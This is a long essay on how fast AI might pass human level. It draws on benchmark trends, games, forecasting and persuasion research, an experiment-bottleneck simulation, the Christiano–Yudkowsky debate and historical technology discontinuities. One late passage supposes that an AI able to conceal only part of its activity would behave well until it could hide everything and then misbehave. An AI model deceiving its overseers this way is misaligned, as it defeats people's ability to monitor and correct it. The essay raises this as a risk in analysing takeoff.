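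The index could also rise steadily even if progress on each of its 41 benchmarks slowed near human level, because models pass humans on different benchmarks at different times, and the index has no marker for human level. Individual scores are uncertain too. The 90% interval for o1-mini, the first reasoning model in Epoch AI's table, is about 5 points wide, or more than four months of progress at the recent rate.

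Rising investment is a more serious problem because, by Bostrom's formula, if effort keeps growing and progress stays constant, difficulty must be growing too. AI might have become much harder to improve at human level without the index showing it, because companies were spending more to compensate. The index also can't show that difficulty jumped at that point rather than rising all along.

Greenblatt argued for smooth progress in the 2025 discussion. He said that measures such as time horizons had advanced without any clear slowdown after GPT-4, and if anything had sped up. In his view, performance rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computing power when developers use it well, so each tenfold increase gives about the same improvement. He acknowledged that training on human text had recently brought lower returns, but he didn't think anything had clearly stalled.

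The proponent of the ceiling replied that this was the wrong measure, because his claim was about what happens within a training run. There, a model goes from random output to roughly human ability without anyone inventing anything, but after that people have to find each improvement. A fast takeoff would require a method that keeps improving the model past human level in the same run. Smooth progress across models that people keep redesigning doesn't show that such a method exists.

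Greenblatt and the proponent agreed about more than it seemed, because they were addressing different questions. Greenblatt was measuring progress from one model to the next, which people outside the companies experience, so his evidence is more relevant to how much warning those people will get. The proponent was asking what could happen if someone found a better training method. AlphaGo Zero's single run doesn't show that such a method is possible for work without a clear winner.

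Others in the discussion doubted that the tests measure the right ability. They argued that a model can keep improving on well-defined problems and still lack whatever lets people do original science or run complicated projects. The index can't rule this out. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* explains that a test is sensitive only to certain skills, and mostly to ability near its level of difficulty. The work for which human examples are hardest to replace is also hard to mark automatically, so an index built from test scores could easily miss a stall there.

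## How much room there is above the best humans

Better training can take AI far past people only on tasks where much better performance is possible. Where the best humans are already close to the limit, even an AI that learned without any human examples would beat them by very little. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that many important tasks are like this.

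### Ability, power and the limits on people

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, rather than intelligence, determines AI's effects on the world. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. For example, someone of average intelligence with a bulldozer can move more earth than a genius with a shovel.

*Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay from The Intrinsic Perspective, illustrates the difference with chess. A mediocre player with a full set of pieces will beat a superintelligence that has only its king and pawns. People in a real conflict could also use better tools than a chess player is allowed. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory points out that they would have AI of their own, such as programs that write code or help design proteins.

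The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show how much room there is above human ability. An AI that is much better than people at planning or persuasion might also use those abilities to get power. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that talking about power instead of intelligence hides more than it explains. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the essay, accepts that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein. But it argues that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and that you couldn't predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing that.

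Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title as the essay, lists three kinds of limit on human ability and gives an example of each:

- **Computation**, as in chess. People can't examine enough moves.
- **Intrinsic limits**, as in writing. The slides don't elaborate, but presumably no novel could be a thousand times better than the best ones we have.
- **Knowledge**, as in medical research. Nobody knows yet which drugs work, and finding out takes experiments.

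More computing power directly removes only the limit on computation. Narayanan's thesis is that most tasks aren't like chess.

The essay also claims that people are near the limit on two tasks, because most of their remaining error comes from chance. It predicts that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The comparison is with trained humans, preferably working in teams and possibly using simple automated tools, so an AI that beats the public or a single expert doesn't refute the prediction. It's less clear what result would refute it, because "meaningfully" could mean almost any margin.

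### Games with a measurable gap

English draughts has the clearest limit. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the work on Chinook, and his colleagues announced that they had solved the game, showing that it ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Even a perfect program therefore can't beat someone who avoids losing mistakes. Marion Tinsley's six draws with Chinook suggest that the best human was very close to the limit, at least as measured by results.

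Chess leaves much more room, since the best program of 2020 was rated nearly 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak rating. Chess has not been solved, so nobody knows how far that program was from perfect play.

Chess handicaps give another measure. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander reports that when computers first beat the world champion, the human became the favorite again if the computer gave up a single pawn. Computers can now give up about 2.4 pawns. The gains have slowed a little, but he thinks it's too early to say they are levelling off. The best humans are therefore at least 2.4 pawns short of perfect play.

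Alexander consulted an AI model, and its guess was that a program could give a grandmaster a handicap of at most three to five pawns and still win, and never a queen. He couldn't follow the explanation, and he says he knows nothing about chess. If the guess is right, chess has a lot of room above the best humans, but a fairly modest material advantage is enough to cancel it out.

A later version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, which implies a gap of about 360 points by the Elo formula. If the earlier version was at least as good as Ke, the best human Go player was roughly 360 Elo points or more below what was possible.

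| Game | Perfect play | How far the best humans are from it |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts | known, and ends in a draw | probably very little, in results |
| Chess | unknown | at least 2.4 pawns, or nearly 700 rating points |
| Go | unknown | at least about 360 rating points |

These games are poor guides to most other work. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* points out that chess is deterministic and hides nothing from the players, so a program can look many moves ahead. A diplomat can't do this, because the other side's plans are secret and there is no list of legal moves. But draughts shares both of these properties with chess, and its champion had hardly any room to improve. So you can't tell how much room a task leaves above the best humans just from whether it resembles a board game.

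### How chance limits prediction

Sometimes we can calculate a limit that applies to any mind. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* does this for a ball bouncing between round disks. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so an initial error the size of an atom grows as big as a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would let you predict only about four more bounces.

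This limits prediction more than play, because a pinball player can use the flippers to hit the ball again long before the twelfth bounce. A machine with faster reactions might play much better than any human even if it couldn't predict much further ahead.

Nobody can calculate the limit for political events, but the mathematics of scoring shows why it exists. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

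Suppose that, given everything anyone could know in advance, an event has probability p, and a forecaster gives it probability f. The expected Brier score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can remove the p(1 − p) part of the error. The rest is the forecaster's own error. If p is 70%, even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average. Someone who says 60% scores 0.22 on average, which is less than 5% worse despite being ten percentage points off.

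This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction hard to test for two reasons. We see only whether an event happened, never p, so we can't tell how much of the best forecaster's error is bad luck. Detecting a difference in skill also takes many questions. If every question were like this one, the worse forecaster would still come out ahead about 22% of the time in a contest with 50 independent questions. You would need about 340 questions for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Even an AI win in a seasonal forecasting contest such as the Metaculus Cup would therefore be weak evidence unless the margin was large or the AI kept winning.

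### AI against superforecasters

Politics should be hard for AI to forecast. The abstract of *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, by Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, calls it an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" because the data are hard to quantify and it's often unclear which past events are comparable. Algorithms still help by combining the forecasts of many people.

Alexander compares AI with people on a scale based on Metaculus results, mostly for geopolitical questions. "Superforecasters" are people with unusually good forecasting records. Alexander calls the figures approximate and says he guessed some of them using rough arithmetic and increasing help from AI.

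| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best AI model without extra software | 20 |
| Crowd of forecasters | 25 |
| Best AI system built for forecasting | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
| Best human team in ideal conditions | 40 to 50 |
| Perfect score | 100 |

On these figures, AI has passed the average person by a wide margin and the crowd by a small one, but not the professionals. The prediction was about trained people, especially teams, so it still holds, though it may not for long. Alexander writes that AI is improving quickly, and he expects to see within a year or two whether it levels off near the best humans. He thinks there's about a 70% chance that it goes far beyond them.

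Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that some questions in ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, are about regularly published data, such as interest rates, share prices and temperatures. The others are about events in the world and come from four public forecasting platforms. AI should do well on the data questions, since they come with long records and quick feedback. An AI could therefore outscore superforecasters overall and still be worse at predicting elections. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to stress this, but the distinction matters for a prediction that mentions only geopolitical events.

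### Guessing where the limit is

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks people may already be close to the limit of prediction. In these markets, people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. In the study, the markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for sports, and 6% smaller for cinema takings. If thousands of people betting real money can barely improve on a simple formula, there may be little room for better forecasts.

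Alexander replies that these percentages look small partly because of what the study compared. For American football, a model that used both teams' records had an error 0.8 percentage points lower than one that used only which team was at home. A prediction market lowered the error by another 0.4 points, half as much as knowing how good the teams were.

Sports leagues also deliberately make results hard to predict, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Politics has no such rules. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than saying 50% every time, while professional forecasters on Metaculus beat the equivalent baseline by 0.13. We therefore can't infer the limit for predicting politics from the limit for sports.

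Alexander then estimates the limit by supposing that AI's eventual lead over the best humans will match some past improvement:

| If AI's lead is as big as | AI's score levels off at | Its forecast when the market says 50% and the event will happen |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| The best human team's lead over professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs' lead over champions | 85 | 62% |

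The forecasts in the last column are averages, and they show that a high score might still mean only a modest improvement in practice. Moving a market from 50% to 54% won't impress many people, but Alexander would be excited by it because he usually consults a market to learn whether something is 55% or 75% likely, not whether it's likely at all.

I wouldn't put much weight on any single row.

The 65 depends on giving the best team, Samotsvety, a score of 50, which comes from the team's own account of its record. One of Alexander's reviewers suggested that 40 was more realistic, and with that score the same method gives 45 instead of 65. The chess row depends on forecasters being as far from perfect as chess players are, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

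The AI Futures Project, whose reply Alexander helped write, also asks why the limit should happen to be at the level of today's best humans. It gives a short history of forecasting. Philip Tetlock began studying forecasters' accuracy around 1985 and eventually identified superforecasters. Around 2015, Metaculus developed better ways to combine people's forecasts. Someone looking for the human limit would have guessed too low by picking professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, or teams of superforecasters without software in 2020.

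The same reply argues that larger populations keep producing more extreme talent. If ability followed a normal distribution, the best person in a village of 100 would be about 2.3 standard deviations above average, the best in a city of a million about 4.8, and the best of eight billion about 6.3. It would be odd if the best of eight billion happened to be the best that physics allows.

This is a good argument against a limit exactly at human level, but it doesn't show that the limit is far above that level. Records can keep falling when there's almost nothing left to gain, as long as each improvement is smaller than the last. The AI Futures Project accepts that the room left in forecasting may be small and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, so the two sides are closer on forecasting than the titles of their essays suggest.

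### Persuasion

The evidence against the prediction about persuasion is stronger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Debate champions and canvassers are clearly trained humans, and a nearly threefold difference is meaningful by any ordinary standard. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and changing someone's opinion in a debate doesn't do that. A donation costs the donor money, though many donors are glad they gave. Persuading someone to hand their savings to a fraudster would be a much clearer case.

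The result therefore doesn't strictly refute the prediction, but it undermines the reason for it. If professional canvassers had been close to the limit of persuasion, nothing could have been nearly three times as effective. Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that people resist much harder when a request would harm them, so the limit is lower for that kind of persuasion. That's plausible, but it's narrower than the claim that human persuaders in general are near the limit.

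### What experiments add to the delay

Medical research may have an enormous amount left to discover, but intelligence alone can't discover it quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new scientific and social knowledge will often require experiments on people or organizations, from drug trials to economic policies, and that society won't let AI developers scale these up quickly. They contrast AlphaZero, which learned board games in hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

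The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. On this view, self-driving cars took decades because AI needed far more examples than a person does, and a better learner would need fewer. This is a good answer for driving but a weaker one for medicine, because a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, however quickly the researchers learn from the results.

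Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to estimate how much intelligence helps when every idea needs a test. Luuk works in research and development at the drug company Pfizer. The simulation works like this:

1. A researcher faces 100 real hypotheses, some already confirmed, plus a number of duds that never lead anywhere. Some hypotheses can't be tested until others have been confirmed.
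2. At each step, the researcher picks one available hypothesis and tests it. The test takes a fixed time, whoever runs it.
3. If the hypothesis improves the overall result, the researcher keeps it, which may open up new ones. Otherwise the time is wasted.
4. The run ends when no real hypotheses remain available to test. Luuk measures the time until the last improvement.

Intelligence is a number, β, between 0 and 1. It is the chance that the researcher picks the best available hypothesis instead of one at random. An ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one has 0.9. If a share r of the available hypotheses would pay off, the chance of success at each step is:

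β + (1 − β)r

When almost everything is a dud, r is close to 0 and the superintelligence succeeds nine times as often, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1. When half the hypotheses would pay off, its chance is 95% and the ordinary researcher's is 55%, so it succeeds only 1.7 times as often. Luuk ran each of his scenarios 100 times:

| Scenario | Duds per real hypothesis | Time per test | Superintelligence is faster by |
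|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already exists | 0 | 1 | 1.8 times |
| The same, with duds | 3 | 1 | 7.5 times |
| Little knowledge, digital work | 9 | 1 | 8.6 times |
| The same, with approval delays | 9 | 1 | 2.8 times |
| Little knowledge, physical work | 9 | 100 | 8.9 times |

In the 1.8 case, most of the answers are already known and good ideas are easy to find, so the ordinary researcher does almost as well. The superintelligence needs about 12 steps and the ordinary researcher about 22. Adding duds raises these numbers to about 13 and 98. The superintelligence gains a much bigger lead without getting any faster, because the duds waste the ordinary researcher's time.

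Luuk calls this a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. Intelligence gives a big advantage only when good ideas are hard to find, but in physical science, finding them also requires slow tests. He accepts that the argument is much weaker for digital work, where tests can be quick.

Approval delays reduce a faster researcher's advantage because they add the same time to both researchers' work. In a hypothetical example, one researcher needs 10 days and the other needs 90, so the first is nine times as fast. A 40-day approval delay for each raises the totals to 50 and 130 days, and the first is then only 2.6 times as fast.

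### What the simulation assumes

The limit of nine comes from the values Luuk chose for β. Nobody has measured how often a human scientist picks the best available experiment. If scientists do so 1% of the time instead of 10%, the limit for the same superintelligence is 90. Luuk tried a researcher at about that level, with a β of 0.009, and the superintelligence was up to 55 times faster.

Even a limited advantage can make research much faster in practice. In the physical scenario, a researcher who always picks the best hypothesis finishes in 902 units of time, or about nine tests. If each test takes a month, that researcher finishes in about nine months, while the ordinary researcher needs about seven years.

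The fixed time per test is the strongest assumption, as Luuk acknowledges. An AI might design an experiment that tests several hypotheses at once, or find a faster substitute. He answers that a new method needs testing too. That's true, but researchers can validate it once and then use it many times. He also says the simulation isn't an empirical model of real AI systems and leaves out discovery by reasoning alone. In his view, reasoning doesn't remove the need for experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

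The simulation also leaves out speed of thought and the number of copies. Thinking takes no time for either researcher, so a faster thinker gains nothing, and each researcher runs one test at a time. Both omissions matter for takeoff, because an AI could think faster and run many copies of itself even if its ideas were no better than a good scientist's.

Suppose a project takes four years of thinking and one year of unavoidable waiting. An AI that thinks no better than the human team but a thousand times faster would need about a day and a half for the thinking, so the project would take just over a year instead of five. Making the AI even faster would barely help, because nearly all the remaining time is waiting. Copies of the AI could shorten the waiting by running experiments side by side, but only if there are enough laboratories and the experiments don't depend on each other's results.

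Copies are less useful for making a single forecast. Averaging many forecasts removes errors that differ between forecasters, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, averaging even an unlimited number of copies can reduce the average squared error by only 20%, not counting the part due to chance.

An AI that only matched the best human forecasting teams could still answer thousands of questions a day, including ones that nobody would pay a team to consider, while the teams have time for only a small number. AI could have the same advantage in persuasion. A canvasser can talk to perhaps thirty people in a day. If one conversation in a hundred changes a vote, that's about one vote every three days. A million conversations with an equally persuasive AI would change ten thousand votes.

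## The case for a gradual passage through human level

An AI only as good as a skilled canvasser or forecaster could still have large effects, because many copies of it could work at once. People who expect a gradual takeoff think effects like these will arrive years before superintelligence does. Their argument is about how people develop technology, so it doesn't require a wide human range. Even if the range were narrow, companies could release several models as AI crossed it.

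### Slightly worse AI comes first

The best-known version of the argument is in *Takeoff speeds*, the 2018 essay by Christiano. It has roughly three steps:

1. It's easier to build an AI that does a valuable task fairly well than one that does it extremely well, so somebody will build the fairly good one first.
2. The fairly good one is already worth almost as much, in money or military power.
3. Many well-funded developers are looking for anything that pays, so they'll build it and use it as soon as they can.

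If all three are true, weaker AI will have changed the world a great deal before the strongest AI arrives. Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising $5 billion to train one that could transform the world but not take it over, since the investors would get six months of enormous profits.

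In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in an online chat, and Christiano then joined him to argue about it. Christiano predicted that AI would gradually become more useful in each field until its output was comparable to people's. AI would then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. Even if a prototype could make itself superintelligent in a day, he argued, a system that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier and become superintelligent first.

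Christiano allowed for exceptions. He thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused for years to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds. He also expected big jumps in neglected fields. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he attributed AlphaGo's leap to how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did. A rich company can easily overtake a few hobbyists but would struggle to overtake an industry that had already spent trillions.

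### Hanson's many small pieces

Hanson argued in 2008 that a capable mind consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge and tools, each useful but none decisive. Teams could copy these pieces or buy them from each other. A project with one brilliant insight would still lack most of what its rivals had, so it couldn't get far ahead of the rest of the world in a week.

The record since then is mixed. Yudkowsky told Christiano that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had refuted Hanson's picture. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, did far better than specialists expected. Yudkowsky thought only DeepMind had known how to combine so many techniques. A single language model can also now translate, write code and solve olympiad problems, whereas Hanson expected specialised systems.

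The main methods in AlexNet, which started the current AI boom in 2012, already existed. AlexNet combined them in a deeper network, which graphics chips had made practical to train. This fits Hanson's view that progress comes from accumulating many parts better than it fits the idea of a single decisive insight, though researchers took years to work out how to use the extra computing power.

Hanson was probably wrong about specialisation, but his conclusion that nobody gets far ahead could still be right, because general systems can also have close rivals. For instance, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported the same score on the same olympiad.

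### Steep curves, thresholds and hindsight

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come before the strongest one, but he doubts that they will come early enough, or do enough, to matter. They could arrive five days before it rather than five years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* uses Everest to suggest that a smooth slope can still be deadly. This is a sound objection to inferring a slow takeoff from smoothness alone. Christiano also needs evidence about the rate of progress, and his estimate of about a year assumes that progress near human level will resemble recent progress.

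Some processes also have thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron leads to some average number of neutrons in the next generation. If you start with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations there are about 45 if that average is 0.999 and about 22 billion if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky used these two averages to argue that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might appear only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

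However, growth just above the threshold is slow. At an average of 1.0001, the number of neutrons takes about 23,000 generations to grow tenfold, compared with about 2,300 at 1.001. A process that improves smoothly has to pass through this slow stretch first. Neutron generations are so short that the slow stretch can still be over quickly, but each generation of AI models has so far taken months.

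Yudkowsky's objection to the second step is stronger. An AI with 95% of the technology needed to transform the world may have much less than 95% of the effect. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. But a currency is useful mainly because other people use it, so a slightly worse one may be worth almost nothing, whereas a slightly worse coding assistant can still write code.

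Regulation could also hide AI's progress. Yudkowsky said that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the wait. Designing one in an hour would therefore change very little. AI might make little difference to the economy until it was strong enough to get around the rules altogether. Christiano replied that factories, robots, solar panels and semiconductors could still improve a lot, and he thought it unlikely that every country would forbid such improvements.

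A more worrying threshold is in the AI's own incentives. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to behave well until it could hide everything, at which point it might misbehave. Its behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities improved smoothly. Weaker AI could still transform the economy first, but people could easily mistake years of good behaviour for evidence that the AI was safe.

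Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would already have found the right approach. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of the world's spending on transport research. Similarly, a trillion dollars could go into AI while a small team made the crucial advance in a neglected part of the field. Competition makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because companies can only compete on approaches they know about.

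Finally, he guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, somebody would find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it. The first self-sustaining nuclear reactor had a predecessor an hour earlier that wasn't quite self-sustaining.

It is easy to find a smooth curve after the fact, as the history of ship sizes shows. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) compares the *Great Eastern*, an unusually large civilian ship, with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if you extend the warships' growth along an exponential curve, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if you use a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster. The best protection against fitting a curve afterwards is to choose the measure in advance, as Christiano did with world output.

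### How often past technologies jumped

The ship comparison comes from a study of how often technologies make sudden leaps. The AI Impacts researchers looked for inventions that might have caused such leaps, chose measures of progress for each, and worked out how fast each measure had been improving beforehand. They then expressed each leap in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a measure was 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so they would record a discontinuity of 95 years.

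They called a discontinuity moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth at least 100. They called it robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new figure was well outside it. Some of the results are below.

| Measure | Invention or period | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per weight of explosive | nuclear weapons | about 7,000 years |
| Speed of messages across the Atlantic | first telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 years |
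| Highest superconducting temperature | a new material, 1987 | 140 years |
| Cotton ginned per person per day | Eli Whitney's gin, 1793 | 10 to 25 years |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 19 years |
| Rating of the best chess program | 1984 to 2018 | none over 10 years |
| Image-recognition errors | AlexNet, 2012 | none over 10 years |
| US deaths from syphilis | penicillin | none over 10 years |

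Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts 37 trends but reports the same central finding, that ten events produced large and robust discontinuities. On average, such discontinuities accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

These figures probably overstate how common leaps are. AI Impacts (2019) had no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for discontinuous ones. A separate study, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 8% of the technologies, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied.

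Measuring leaps in years also makes them look larger in slow-moving fields. Columbus's second voyage, which averaged 5.8 knots, counts as a discontinuity of 1,465 years in transatlantic travel because there had been almost no progress before it. In a fast-moving field, a leap has to be enormous to count. If AI takes five to ten years to cross the human range, as Yudkowsky's defence of his drawing suggested, it could leap across most of the range at once without reaching AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. The finding that chess programs and AlexNet had no such discontinuity is therefore weaker evidence for a gradual takeoff than it sounds. For AlexNet, the researchers also had only two years of earlier results.

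The nuclear case partly supports both sides. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, which is the sort of leap Yudkowsky has in mind. But AI Impacts found no clear sign of a leap in explosive power per dollar. Christiano's argument is about usefulness, so he could accept a huge leap on a technical measure if the economic effects still grew gradually.

### The olympiad bet

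Yudkowsky and Christiano spent a long time in 2021 looking for something to bet on and found very little. Their clearest disagreement was over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put his probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16%. He gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem.

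AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, and a comment on Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result. Yudkowsky therefore won, but by only one bit of evidence, because he had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit. Both men thought a gold was unlikely. An early trader on a prediction market about the bet pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, which was still much closer to the outcome than either man's estimate.

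Christiano said at the time that the result would tell us little about whether progress is continuous, because theorem-proving had attracted little investment and had no clear trend to extrapolate. But he also said a gold would move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%, since it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than gradual scaling. A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, reports a similar shift in the chance of a fast takeoff by the world-output test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

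AI also won gold in a way Christiano hadn't expected. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, written before the 2025 contest, he said his main worry in 2021 had been that a fairly traditional theorem-proving program would win in a year when the gold cutoff was 28 points or lower out of 42. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve the hard, unstructured problems. But Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that the company's language model didn't rely on a narrow method built for the task. Christiano had also admitted that public progress in mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he'd expected.

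### Investment, revenue and coding

Christiano's broader forecasts have done better. In 2021 he estimated that AI research spending was about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions before the strongest AI arrived. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. Much of this pays for data centres that serve customers rather than for research, so it isn't directly comparable with Christiano's estimate. But investment has clearly grown very fast while AI is still weaker than the systems the two men were arguing about.

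OpenAI's revenue has grown too. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that its annualized revenue had risen from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. This growth supports Christiano, who expected large revenue before the strongest AI, though it is still well short of the trillions he eventually expected. It doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who had allowed that AI companions powered by GPT-6 might be a hundred-billion-dollar industry by 2031.

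Christiano was much less accurate about revenue from AI coding. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would soon bring in less than $10 million a year and that this would then double annually, which would give at most about $320 million by 2026. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing one source, that the annualized revenue of Anthropic, whose Claude models are popular with programmers, had passed $65 billion. If only 1% of that came from coding, Anthropic alone would be earning twice Christiano's figure.

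The growth hasn't been very even either. According to a May 2026 report in the French outlet Clubic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about 80 times in the first quarter. Both roughly tripled in three months at that rate. Yudkowsky had suggested a bet on Codex that he would win if its income was "jumpier" than a smooth exponential, and had said he would look for a big jump in a lightly regulated business like coding. The terms were never settled, but he might well have won.

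Progress in coding ability looks smoother than progress in income. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses mostly software tasks, gives the length of task at which each model succeeds half the time. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%, but the correction hardly changes the pattern. The roughly ninetyfold rise took more than two and a half years and went through many intermediate models. This is close to Christiano's prediction of crappy coding assistants followed by slightly less crappy ones.

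His prediction that they would greatly speed up coding is harder to judge. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

Christiano's least successful forecast was about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. He expected that competitors would erode its markup and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $96 billion. Revenue doesn't measure markup, but this growth suggests that Nvidia isn't losing its lead.

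The scoring is somewhat unfair to Christiano, because he made more predictions that could fail. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have the right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Christiano complained that someone who expects events to prove him right should say in advance what those events will be. Yudkowsky did sometimes volunteer evidence. Elsewhere in their 2021 discussions, he offered one result as an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. He then said that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play, falsified Christiano's view if the result was true.

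### World output hasn't tested the theory yet

Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it doubles over a one-year period. Some critics object to any claim that events have already vindicated him, because by this test takeoff hasn't started and its speed can't be judged yet. World output was growing by 3% to 4% a year when he and Yudkowsky argued, and it still isn't close to the 19% a year needed to double in four years.

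The two men did discuss an earlier sign, a year in which world output grows by 10%. Christiano thought this would very likely happen before AI could end the world. It hasn't happened yet, but Yudkowsky agreed that it would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, provided AI was clearly the cause and the growth wasn't just a recovery from a pandemic.

History offers little guidance on the test. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for past periods in which world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. One candidate is the 300 years after 1300, when output doubled after failing to do so in the previous 1,200 years. But output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300, so he doesn't count this as a true example.

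If superintelligence is only a few years away, economic output may not have time to double before it arrives. The takeoff would then count as fast, even if AI had crossed the human range gradually.

### What experts expected

Before any of this evidence existed, most surveyed experts expected superintelligence to take longer than two years after human-level AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 with 170 responses from about 550 people. It asked respondents to imagine a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, then to give the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30.

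| Group | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| **Everyone** | **10%** | **75%** |

The artificial general intelligence group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so it strongly influenced the overall median of 75% for the thirty-year horizon. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, and only 29 of the most-cited authors replied. AI Impacts later asked larger groups of machine-learning researchers a similar question, in 2016 and 2022, and the median for the two-year horizon was again 10%.

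These surveys are more useful as a record of what respondents believed than as forecasts. In the 2012–13 survey, 48% of respondents expected cognitive science to be among the biggest contributors to human-level AI, while only 40% chose artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's large language models.

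## Whether AI that does AI research speeds up its own progress

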